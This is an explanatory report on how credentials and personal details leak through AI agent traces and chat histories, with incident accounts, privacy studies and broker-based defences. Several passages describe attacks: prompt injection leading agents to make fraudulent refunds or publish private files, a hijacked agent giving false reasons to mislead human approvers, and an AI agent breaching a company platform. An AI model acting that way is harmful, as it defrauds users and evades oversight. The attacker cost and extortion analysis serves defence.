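| Unredacted credentials in a small number of those traces | Some of the online business tools that Cursor used |
| Access to those tools | Archived source code, customer-support emails, usage figures, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team |
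| A credential from this internal data | The cache from which Cursor served extensions (add-ons) to its users |
| Control of files in the cache | Potentially, the computers of developers who downloaded a tampered extension |

Cursor followed the principle of least privilege in making the bucket read-only, since Fireworks didn't need to change the traces. But the attacker only needed to read them, because they contained credentials with wider permissions than the key that opened the bucket.

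Cursor does not explain why customers' coding sessions would contain credentials for Cursor's own tools. Presumably some of the traces came from its own staff, who would use the product. The support emails held credentials because people who ask for help with a broken connection often send the key with the question, as the bookkeeper did.

On 29 October the attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache. They were available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the extension tried to install a lasting backdoor for remote login. It carried Anthropic's genuine extension identifier, so users had no obvious reason to suspect it. The attempt failed on most Windows and Mac computers because the malicious code contained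 errors and usually lacked administrator rights. Where it succeeded, uninstalling the extension would not remove the backdoor. Anthropic's own systems and its genuine extension were unaffected.

Cursor reports that fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode had traces in the bucket, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. The attacker did not get the prompts or code of anyone using Privacy Mode, customers' code repositories, or live traffic to the models. The attacker also did not reach Cursor's production systems, its release-signing keys, or the separate system that ships the application. Keeping that last system separate mattered because far more people would have been at risk if the attacker had been able to tamper with Cursor itself rather than with one extension.

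Both percentages are upper limits, and they are small partly because the bucket held few people's traces. The 0.01% figure is a share of all customers, so it is a poor guide to how often a stored trace contains a secret. If Cursor had a million customers, all outside Privacy Mode, at most 500 people would have had traces exposed and at most 100 would have had credentials exposed. At those limits, one in five people whose traces leaked would also have had a credential exposed. The true ratio could be higher or lower, and the two percentages may not count the same groups.

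*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises two bulletins in which Fireworks gave its account. In the first, Fireworks said that on 6 October it had discovered someone using its internal credentials to read environment variables, including API keys and tokens, in evaluation jobs (tests of a model) that belonged to a limited number of customers. At that point it had no evidence that the intruder had reached anyone's datasets. On 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42, Fireworks said the attacker had also reached datasets, billing information and incomplete model weights. It disclosed the second break-in, which happened on 24 October, at the same time.

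Cursor's key could have been among those environment variables, but this is a guess. Fireworks has not explained how the attacker got its internal credentials. The ride-hailing company Uber also traced a loss to Fireworks. On 7 October someone used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. The dates are consistent with a single intrusion causing the losses at Cursor, Notion and Uber, but David points out that no public statement confirms this.

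The breach closely follows Kenney and colleagues' chain until the trigger. Their triggers all involve getting an agent to reveal or misuse a secret, but here the attacker could copy old traces without needing an agent, so better defences against prompt injection would have made no difference. Persistence mattered more. Most of the traces were from 2025, so the credentials that worked in October 2026 had probably been stored for most of a year or longer. If Cursor had replaced them in the meantime, the copies would have been useless.

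### One key in ten thousand traces

Even if redaction misses a live key in only one trace out of 10,000, a million traces will contain about 100 live keys, and an attacker may need only one. The attacker in the Cursor incident used a small number of keys from the traces to reach the extension cache.

If r is the share of traces that contain a live key, and the keys are spread independently, the chance of finding at least one key in n traces is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at one in 10,000, this gives:

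| Traces stolen | Expected number of live keys | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Practically 100% |

The imaginary firm would collect 60,000 traces in a year if its twelve staff each had 20 conversations with the assistant on each of 250 working days. At this leak rate, the traces would contain six live keys on average, as many as the configuration file. Even if the firm moved that file into a well-guarded vault, both the firm and the monitoring service would still have the keys in the traces.

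The rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration. Cursor's report doesn't give the number of traces, so outsiders can't calculate the real rate for that bucket. The rate could be higher for coding agents. Kenney and colleagues cite GitGuardian's finding that 4.61% of 69.6 million public repositories, about one in 22, contained at least one secret in 2024. An agent that works in such a repository may read the secret into its trace. However, Kenney and colleagues caution that detecting a secret doesn't show that it is live, and an agent usually reads only part of a repository.

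Keys are also unlikely to be spread independently across records. An assistant that reads the same configuration file in ten sessions leaves ten copies of each key in it, so 100 finds might be only ten different keys. This clustering lowers the chance that a small sample contains any key, but it offers little protection when an attacker copies the whole store.

A thief can find the keys easily because many services begin them with a recognisable series of characters. Ordinary software can search a million traces for these patterns without anybody reading the conversations. Redaction tools rely on the same patterns, and even a tool that caught 99% of the 100 keys would miss one on average.

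A single stolen key can cost its owner a lot of money. The group behind the Fireworks break-ins wanted money, and Fireworks linked its breaches to a wider series in which criminals hijack companies' access to language models and resell it. Greig reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has seen fraudulent charges in such cases exceed $100,000 in a single day and total $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the access.

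The owner of an exposed key can revoke it before a thief uses it, but someone has to tell them which key it is. Cursor sent the administrators of affected teams a list of the specific keys to replace and asked the services that had issued them to revoke them. Warning owners is harder with the Notion chats that attackers may have taken from Fireworks, because most of the transcripts could not be attributed to anyone, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). If one of those transcripts contains a working key, the thief can use it, and Notion may have no way of knowing whom to warn.

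## What can an attacker learn from a stolen conversation history?

A conversation history can be worth stealing even if it contains no keys. People tell an assistant about their health, money, colleagues and employer's plans. A thief can now use a language model to read all of it.

Suppose that someone at the imaginary firm makes three requests one evening. She asks the assistant to soften a note telling the owner that she needs Tuesday mornings off again, because the hospital has moved her infusions. She asks it to check a speech thanking her brass band, since she is playing the euphonium solo at Saturday's regional final. Then she asks how to tell the staff that the Leeds shop will close in March, and adds that only she and the owner know. Her name appears nowhere, but a thief could learn four kinds of thing:

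| Kind of knowledge | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated outright | She has hospital infusions on Tuesday mornings | She wrote it |
| Inferred attributes | She probably has a long-term illness and a senior job | Repeated infusions often treat chronic conditions, and owners tend to tell senior staff about closures first |
| Identity | Her name | The concert programme lists the soloist |
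| Knowledge of the organisation | The Leeds shop will close in March, and the staff don't know | She wrote it, but it concerns the firm and her colleagues |

Attribute inference means working out facts about a person that they did not state. The conclusions can be wrong. For example, some people have infusions for a few weeks to treat low iron, and the owner may simply have told a friend about the shop.

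### What people state outright

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied complete ChatGPT histories that paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated in February 2026. A model sorted 1.24 million of the volunteers' messages and found personal information in 34.5% of them. Of the messages with personal information, about a quarter concerned work or education, 19% habits and lifestyle, 12% mood or personality, and 11% location. Just under 2%, or about 8,000 messages, concerned account credentials.

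Half of the volunteers had disclosed something within the first 14% of their history. Disclosures then continued at a fairly steady rate, so a thief who gets only part of a history will usually get some of them.

The 34.5% may be too high, because the model was instructed to assume that whatever a user asks about concerns that user, unless the user clearly says otherwise. If the firm's bookkeeper asks how bankruptcy works because his brother is in trouble, the model could count bankruptcy as a fact about the bookkeeper. The figure could also be too low, because people who will hand over their whole history for a fee presumably have less to hide than most.

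### What a model can infer

Zaman and Garimella also tested what a model could work out about people from messages in which they did not describe themselves. They left out users with ten or fewer messages, then removed every message in which the model detected a statement about the user's own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, which left 1,057 users. They asked Llama 3.3, which anyone can download and run, to guess each user's age bracket, gender and country, and compared its guesses with the volunteers' records.

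They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Take the women. The model labelled 237 users as women, and 181 of them were, so its precision was 0.76. The group contained 360 women, so its recall, the share of them that it found, was 0.50. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 of 0.61 for the women (from unrounded figures). A model cannot get a high F1 by labelling everyone a woman, which would give perfect recall but poor precision, or by labelling only the one user it is most sure is a woman. A weighted F1 averages the groups' scores in proportion to their size, so 360 women at 0.61 and 697 men at 0.84 give a weighted score of 0.76 for gender.

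| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | A simpler statistical program | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The country score of 0.86 is the most impressive, but it probably overstates how well the model can infer where someone is from. Many of the Brazilians were easy to identify because they wrote in Portuguese. The filter looked for statements about age, gender and background, and the paper is inconsistent about whether a separate step removed place names. If messages about rent in Lagos stayed in, the model earned some of its score by reading the location rather than inferring it.

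The model identified gender correctly for 76% of these users, but a thief who guessed "man" every time would have been correct for 66%. On age, the model barely beat the simpler program. But with only the first 5% of each history, it already scored 0.70 for country and 0.71 for gender.

The errors fell very unevenly:

| Group | Users | Share the model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
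| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men and gave no usable answer for another 14. It placed no user aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket. Of the 200 users whose country it got wrong, it labeled 113 as American or British.

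Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four stereotypes in them. The model inferred that users were male from technical questions, Western from technical skill, American from fluent English, and young from an interest in modern software. A model's explanation doesn't always match how it reached its answer, but here the errors fit the stereotypes closely. If the firm's bookkeeper were a 58-year-old woman who asked about spreadsheets and Linux, the model would probably lead a thief to think she was a young man.

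Search histories can reveal some traits better than chat histories do. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian volunteers. The chats gave the best guesses of age, education and voting preference, while searches did better on gender, religion and income.

### What a false profile can do

A wrong guess sometimes protects the person it is about. For example, a fraudster who used this model to find people over 45 would have missed all 59 of them.

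A wrong guess can also do harm that a correct one would not. If a thief wrongly concludes that the bookkeeper is bankrupt and threatens to tell his employer, the thief would quote the bookkeeper's own words, making the claim look well founded. The bookkeeper would have to reveal his brother's affairs to refute it. If the thief sells the profile, a buyer has no easy way to tell which entries the bookkeeper wrote and which a model guessed. Zaman and Garimella worry about the same errors in profiles held lawfully, which could affect the offers of credit, work or housing a person sees. They did not measure any of these consequences.

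In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a tool had drawn from their own histories. The users were more often curious than upset, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, typically because it misrepresented them or because they had not expected anyone to use their conversations that way. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps having the inferences than with the company that ran the chatbot having them. The study did not cover thieves, but users would presumably be even less comfortable with a thief having the inferences.

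### Conversations about mental health

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, measured how much personal information a single conversation reveals. They drew 240 profiles from a national American health survey, each with 21 attributes such as age, occupation, depression and counselling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person in each profile and was told to write casually and keep personal details private. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that had not seen the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation, usually about a dozen user messages long, and made up to three guesses for each attribute in the profile.

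In a typical conversation, its first guess was right for about 7 of the 21 attributes, and one of its three guesses was right for 8 or 9. In the most extreme case, it got 11 right on the first guess and 15 within three. The recovered profile described a 43-year-old married mother with a master's degree who treated patients in a hospital, had an anxiety disorder and depression, and had received counselling in the past year. A colleague could probably have recognised her from that. How much a conversation revealed hardly depended on how distressed the simulated person was.

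The people in these conversations were invented, and they talked about their illnesses more readily than real people do. The model found evidence of how depressed the speaker was in 86% of the invented conversations, compared with 27% of a set of real counselling transcripts. It found evidence of age in 47% of the invented conversations and 88% of the real ones. A thief with real conversations would therefore probably learn less about diagnoses than these results suggest, and more about who the speaker was. The three-guess figures are also inflated because some attributes have few possible values, such as the distress scale, which has only three.

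When GPT-5.4 gave an answer, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. It named the speaker's sex in only 61 conversations and was right in all of them, whereas Llama 3.3 had to choose a gender for every user and was wrong about nearly half the women. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but an attacker doesn't need to profile every user. One who acts only on a model's well-supported guesses will make fewer mistakes than the averages imply.

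### What an assistant's emails reveal

An agent's emails to outsiders can also reveal things it was told to keep confidential. A thief who has only the firm's sent mail, or only Mrs Okoro's inbox, could learn these things without seeing the conversation history.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an assistant a sensitive fact about a fictional user and has it answer routine messages about hotels, flights and meals. A second model then tries to infer that fact from only the incoming message and the reply. For example, the assistant might ask a hotel for a small fridge for temperature-sensitive medication, which could suggest that the user has diabetes even though the reply never mentions it.

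When instructed to protect privacy, three of the five models tested named the secret outright in fewer than 1% of cases. But the second model could still work it out in 25.2% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol, 16.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, excluding cases in which it would have guessed right anyway. These figures are higher than the rate for a single email because Huang and colleagues had each assistant write five replies and counted a leak if any of them let the second model guess the secret within three tries.

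### Putting a name to a transcript

The missing labels on most of the Notion chats at Fireworks protect their authors only if nobody can identify them from the text.

The strongest evidence that a model can identify an author from their writing comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. They gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web search, list of possible authors or other samples of the person's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Nobody had published those reviews, so the model could not have memorised them. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

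The model's success depended heavily on how much the author had published elsewhere. On Reddit, its success rate rose from 2% for people who had not posted in that community for a year to 69% for those with more than 500 posts. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. Its reported confidence was also a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the recent public texts, it identified the right person 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of 25% or more.

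Most people who use an office assistant have not published enough for a model to know their style. But a thief may know where a history came from, which narrows the set of people who could have written it. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a list of 3,672 possible reviewers, its success in identifying who wrote a sample of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%. A history stolen from the imaginary firm could have come from only twelve people, whose names may well be on the firm's website.

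A model can also identify people without recognizing their writing style, by looking up details they mention, such as the euphonium solo. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues warn that these people are easier to find than most because they hadn't been trying to hide.

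Interviews are closer to conversations with an assistant, and results on them vary widely. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific publications. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with public web pages, and the best models identified 47 to 48% of them. When they masked the names in a sample of interviews that models had identified, 85% were still identified by at least one model.

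But when they tried all 1,250 real interviews in the collection Li had used, which covered many occupations, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). They had no list of the true names, so they may have missed some matches. For an ordinary office worker, 3.4% is probably a better guide than 48%, although a year of conversations contains many more clues than one interview.

A stolen history reveals more once an attacker can name its owner. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave an agent 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, choosing ones that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. Ko and colleagues point out that searches about an illness, a lawsuit or a debt are then linked to a named person. A thief relying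 on the agent in Lermen and colleagues' test would have attached somebody else's history to the 25 people it wrongly named.

### An organisation's plans and people

A company's conversation history can reveal its plans and who is working on them. The largest reported example is Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. More than 43,000 employees can use Lilli to discuss clients and search the firm's research.

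On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, pointed its own AI agent at Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had no login but could read and change the whole production database within two hours. The database held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, on subjects including strategy, clients' business, finances, and mergers and acquisitions. The agent could also read individual employees' search histories, which showed what they were working on. CodeWall's founder told The Stack, a technology news site, that the model usage for the attack cost $20.

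McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours of confirming it. The firm said in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) that an investigation with outside forensic specialists had found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else had accessed client data or clients' confidential information. CodeWall also reported 728,000 files, but a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, that the agent had reached only a list of file names, and that the files themselves were stored elsewhere and "were never at risk".

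Both accounts could be true. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026), a personal commentary, points out that CodeWall did not distinguish between the data its agent could have reached, the data it opened and the data it copied. The 46.5 million may be the number of rows in a database that the agent mostly left unread. CodeWall had a product to sell and published no evidence that would settle the question, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* relies on CodeWall's post alone. McKinsey's statement covers client information and leaves open whether anyone read employees' other messages.

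The size of the archive is at least believable. CodeWall says Lilli receives more than 500,000 prompts a month. Over two and a half years, that rate produces 15 million prompts, or 30 million messages including the replies. The case is good evidence that one company had gathered tens of millions of messages in one place and that an outsider found a way in, but it is not evidence that a thief has ever used them.

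Much of a stolen history's value to an attacker would lie in patterns that no single message shows. If five consultants start searching for the same small manufacturer in one week, and one of them specialises in mergers, an attacker can guess at a deal before either company announces it. At the imaginary firm, a year of requests would show who approves refunds, which customers complain and when the owner is on holiday.

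### The cost of reading an archive

Nobody could read 46.5 million messages by hand. If the messages averaged 75 words, the archive would contain about 3.5 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 116 years of full-time work to read it.

A model could do it for roughly the price of one employee. Desai and colleagues paid $27 to have GPT-6.1 Sol analyse 1,000 documents at its standard price, including a written explanation for each. Their documents averaged 751 words, about as long as ten 75-word messages. If a thief sent messages in batches of that size, the cost would depend on their length as follows:

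| Average message | Words in the archive | Cost of reading all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 1.2 billion | $42,000 |
| 75 words | 3.5 billion | $125,000 |
| 200 words | 9.3 billion | $334,000 |

At the same rate, reading the imaginary firm's 60,000 conversations a year would cost about $1,600, or 2.7 cents per conversation, if each were around 750 words long. By the attacker's earlier calculation, reading everything is profitable on average if one conversation in 10,000 brings in more than $270.

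A real thief would probably spend less. Ordinary software could first pick out the conversations that mention a diagnosis, a merger or a bank account. If those make up 1% of an archive like Lilli's, the middle estimate falls to $1,250. Labeling conversations "useful" or "not useful" also takes less model output than writing the explanations that Desai and colleagues asked for. The thief could also run an open model such as Llama 3.3 on their own hardware, or use a stolen model account. Traces would cost more to process than these estimates because they are longer.

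### Fraud, extortion and impersonation

Thieves have already used some of these methods, while others are only plausible:

| Use | What the thief takes from the history | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into other systems | Credentials | Documented: an attacker did this to Cursor |
| Extortion | Illnesses, debts, unannounced plans | Documented with stolen therapy notes, plausible with AI conversations |
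| Payment fraud | Names, invoices and timing | Plausible |
| Impersonation | A person's writing style | Partly demonstrated in an experiment |
| Trading or competing on inside knowledge | Mergers, closures and prices | Plausible |

The closest precedent for extortion is the theft of patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. In 2020 someone emailed its patients individually, demanding about €200 from each to keep their therapy notes private. Therapists had written those notes, but a person who confides in a chatbot leaves a similar record in their own words. The woman at the imaginary firm could receive such an email about her infusions. The owner could receive one threatening to tell the staff about the Leeds shop before he does.

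Material can be less sensitive and still be useful for fraud. The assistant's history shows that Mrs Okoro disputes an invoice and that the sales manager moved her call to Friday. On Friday morning, a fraudster could email her an apology, a corrected invoice and new bank details. She would have little reason to be suspicious, because as far as she knows only the firm is aware of the dispute. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, argue that models will let criminals prepare personal approaches like this on a large scale. They base this on what models can do, not on a count of victims.

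In a small test of impersonation, Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a community, and had it write two comments in that person's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. Among the 166 accounts that the model had good knowledge of and could recognise from real comments, it named the target for at least one imitation in 74 cases (45%). It never named the target among the 149 accounts that it had no knowledge of and could not recognise.

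A stolen history could make up for that lack of familiarity, because it gives the thief a year of the victim's own writing to copy. It is unclear whether the imitation would fool a colleague, because the only judge in the test was a model. A colleague might be easier to fool than the model, since few people check the style of an email from the sales manager when it mentions the right customer and invoice.

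## Can an agent use credentials without holding them?

An agent can use a credential it doesn't hold if a separate service, called a credential broker, adds the credential after the request leaves the agent. The imaginary firm's program already hides the six credentials from the model, but they are still in a file on the office computer, and using a broker takes them off that computer.

### One brokered request

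Suppose the firm has moved its six credentials to a broker on a separate machine, and the sales manager asks the assistant to refund Mrs Okoro $40.

1. The model returns a tool call that names a service (payments), an action (refund) and the details (the invoice number and $40).
2. The program sends this to the broker, with proof that the request comes from the firm's assistant and not from some other program.
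3. A policy check compares the request with rules that the firm wrote in advance. These might approve refunds up to $100, send larger ones to the owner and refuse payouts to new bank accounts.
4. If the check approves, the broker takes the payments key from its vault, adds it to the request and sends the request to the payment service. The broker's settings fix the address, so the model cannot have the key sent anywhere else.
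5. The payment service makes the refund and replies. The broker logs the request and passes back the reply, which doesn't include the key.

The history and the trace now show that the assistant made a refund through the payments connection, and a thief can't use that information to sign in anywhere. The program's proof of identity in step 2 is also a credential, but it works only at the broker, which still applies its rules.

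The policy check has to be outside the model and run on every request. A model that is following an attacker's instructions would approve the attacker's requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that holding a valid credential doesn't show that the person behind the task authorised a particular action.

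Some companies already run agents this way. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic changed its hosted agent service. In the earlier design, code written by Claude ran in the same isolated environment as the credentials, so an injected instruction only had to get Claude to read its own settings. Relying on tokens with narrow permissions would have meant assuming what Claude could not do with them, and the models kept improving, so Anthropic instead put the tokens for outside tools in a vault that this environment cannot reach. A proxy (a program that forwards requests) fetches the right token for each call. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a variant in which a firewall run by the hosting company Vercel adds credentials as requests leave.

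*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, places a small proxy beside each agent. An audit had found keys scattered across the agents' settings files, some of them readable by anyone on the machine. An attacker who takes over an agent can use the proxy but does not get the keys. The proxy also limits the number, size and destination of requests.

### Separating the decision from the credentials

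*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes splitting the broker in two. One part checks each request against the rules and signs its decision, without ever having access to a credential. The other part holds the credentials and acts only on signed approvals. Hartman submitted the proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. It was an individual submission with no formal standing and was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Another draft, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), would keep OAuth tokens away from agents.

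| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What the attacker still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Make any request that the rules allow | Approve requests or copy stored credentials |
| The part that decides | Approve any request | Copy credentials |
| The part that holds credentials | Copy the credentials it handles | Sign approvals |

The split protects less than the table may suggest. An attacker who controls both the agent and the deciding part can approve the agent's requests, and the part that holds the credentials will carry them out. An attacker inside that part doesn't need approvals. The split is most useful against smaller failures, such as a bug in the code that interprets requests, which might let a bad request through but would not expose a key.

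Under the draft, the agent also gives a written reason for each request, such as posting a weekly summary. The component that decides on requests must ignore this reason and consider only the agent's identity, the service and action, and the agent's usual behaviour, so a hijacked agent can't use a false reason to pass the automatic check. The reason goes into the log for later investigators. However, the draft sends riskier requests to a human approver and shows that person the agent's reason, which could mislead them. Hartman's conclusion that no risk remains from manipulated reasons if people follow the specification therefore seems too optimistic.

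### Sixteen probes of one vault

Kenney and colleagues tested a working broker, their employer's Corvic Security Vault, in two experiments on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the isolated environment that the product provides for agents, gave the code the name of one connection, and checked whether it could find or leak the credential. One experiment used a connection to GitHub, and the other used a connection to FRED, an economic-data service. They made 16 scored probes and set each expected result in advance.

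| What the group tested | Probes |
|---|---|
| Whether the vault adds the credential only for the connection's own address | 5 |
| Whether the code's environment variables contain credentials | 2 |
| Whether credentials are in the usual places on disk | 2 |
| Whether the code can see the credential it is using | 2 |
| Whether unrelated services receive the credential | 2 |
| Whether the code can get a login from the cloud machine it runs on | 2 |
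| Whether an approved request works | 1 |

All 16 met the expected security outcome. The code could read 20 environment variables, but none contained a recognisable secret, and it found no credential files in 12 common locations. Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no credential. OpenAI's service rejected a request because it lacked a login, even while the GitHub connection was active. Requests for the cloud machine's own credentials went unanswered.

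The calls to the echo services and to OpenAI were negative controls, in which the credential should not appear. A vault that never added credentials to any request would also pass these controls, so Kenney and colleagues needed a positive control too. In that test, the code supplied no credential, but GitHub accepted the request and returned the account's identity, so the vault must have added one.

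The positive control for FRED failed. FRED requires its key in the web address, but the vault was configured to put it in a header, a separate part of the request, and FRED responded that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored function and security separately, and they describe this as a functional failure with a secure outcome. The failure also makes the FRED experiment less informative, because without a successful FRED request, the clean results from the echo services could mean either that the vault withheld the key from them or that it wasn't sending the key at all. The GitHub experiment doesn't have this problem.

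Kenney and colleagues tested their own product with only 16 probes, which they chose themselves. Even if the probes had been chosen at random, a vault that failed one in six would pass all 16 about 5% of the time. They did not test redirects, in which a permitted address forwards a request somewhere else, or an attack on the permitted service itself. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts credentials or isolates customers from each other. The experiments are good evidence that the GitHub connection worked as designed that day, but they provide little evidence of how well the vault would withstand a determined attacker.

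### Risks that remain with a broker

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats with and without the vault, using the same 25-point scale of expert judgment as before. Five of them show the pattern:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| An attacker finds a credential where the agent runs | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
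| Prompt injection through outside material | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

The rating for excessive permissions barely falls because a broker doesn't change what a service allows a credential to do. If the firm's payments key also allows payouts, an agent can still make them when the key is in a vault. To prevent this, the firm has to narrow the key's permissions or write stricter rules for the broker. In an experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), broad credentials allowed 1,649 requests outside the agent's task, while narrowly scoped ones allowed none.

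Prompt injection remains a substantial risk because it influences which actions the agent chooses. If the assistant refunds a fraudster $90 because of instructions in an email, the request comes from the right program, is for a permitted action and goes to the right address, so the broker adds the key and sends it. A broker would not have stopped Noma Labs from getting GitHub's agent to post a private file publicly.

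The steep fall for pasted secrets presumably depends on people no longer pasting them. A broker can't protect a key it was never given, such as the one for the bookkeeper's courier. Kenney and colleagues recommend that chat software detect and block keys and offer a one-click way to set up a connection instead.

### Short-lived tokens, token exchange and binding

A broker that forwards every request adds delay, has to handle each service's format, and cuts the agent off from every account when it fails. Hartman therefore prefers to give the agent a temporary credential where the service supports it. The broker uses the long-lived credential to obtain a token that lasts seconds or minutes, and the agent calls the service directly with that token.

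*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to do this, called token exchange. A program presents one token to the server that issues tokens and receives another, which can have fewer permissions and expire sooner. The new token can also name both the person who gave the task and the agent doing it, so the calendar service's log could show that the assistant moved Mrs Okoro's call on the sales manager's behalf.

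The firm would need both methods:

| Account | What the broker keeps | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, calendar and file storage | Refresh tokens | Short-lived access tokens |
| Code host | Private key | A short-lived token for particular repositories |
| Customer database | Password | Only the results |
| Payments | API key | Only the results |

Many agent tools resemble the last two rows. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. If a service accepts only fixed keys, a broker generally has to forward the agent's requests to keep the key from the agent.

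Refresh tokens belong in the broker because each one represents all the access the user granted. The IETF's guide to OAuth security, published in January 2025, calls them an attractive target. One safeguard in the guide is rotation, in which the server issues a new refresh token at every use and cancels the old one. If a thief and the real program both use copies of the same token, one of them will eventually present a cancelled token. The server cannot determine which is the thief, so it revokes the current token too, and the user has to authorise the program again.

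Another safeguard is to bind a token to its holder, so that it is no longer a bearer token. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, define a method called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession):

1. The program creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It proves that it has the private key when it asks for a token, and the server ties the token to the public key.
3. With each request, the program sends the token and a fresh signature covering the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
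4. The service checks the signature against the public key and refuses the request if they don't match.

When a token is bound to a private key, someone who copies only the token cannot make the signature needed to use it. Binding is stronger if the key is in a security chip that makes signatures but never releases the key. Ganesan proposes this for agents, with the program rather than the model supplying the address that goes into the signature, but has not fully built the design. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, argues that binding matters more for agents than for people, because agents' tokens usually last longer and are more likely to pass through other tools and agents.

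Binding a token to a key doesn't stop an attacker who runs code inside the program that holds the key. Fett and colleagues point out that such code can have its own requests signed, and they treat this as an attack DPoP can't prevent. A valid signature also shows only that the right program sent a request, not that the request is appropriate.

### A compromise that lasts seven hours

Suppose an attacker gets into the firm's assistant at 9 a.m., and the firm doesn't notice and revoke the assistant's access until 4 p.m. The assistant's access tokens last one hour.

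| What the attacker has | How long it works |
|---|---|
| A copy of a fixed API key | 7 hours |
| A copy of an access token | At most 1 hour |
| A copy of an access token bound to a private key that the attacker lacks | Not at all |
| Control of the agent | 7 hours |

A one-hour token copied at 9 a.m. stops working by 10 a.m., even if nobody notices the theft. But an attacker who still controls the agent can have it request another token at 10 a.m. The broker issues one because the request comes from the right program and asks for something the rules allow. The attacker can repeat this every hour until the agent's access is revoked at 4 p.m. Even then, a token issued at 3:59 p.m. could work for almost another hour on services that don't immediately check whether a token has been revoked.

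If the firm cut the token lifetime from an hour to a minute, a copied token would be nearly useless. This matters because thieves may try stolen keys within half an hour, as some did in October 2026. But the attacker inside the agent would still have seven hours and would request tokens more often. Only faster detection or stricter rules would limit that attacker.

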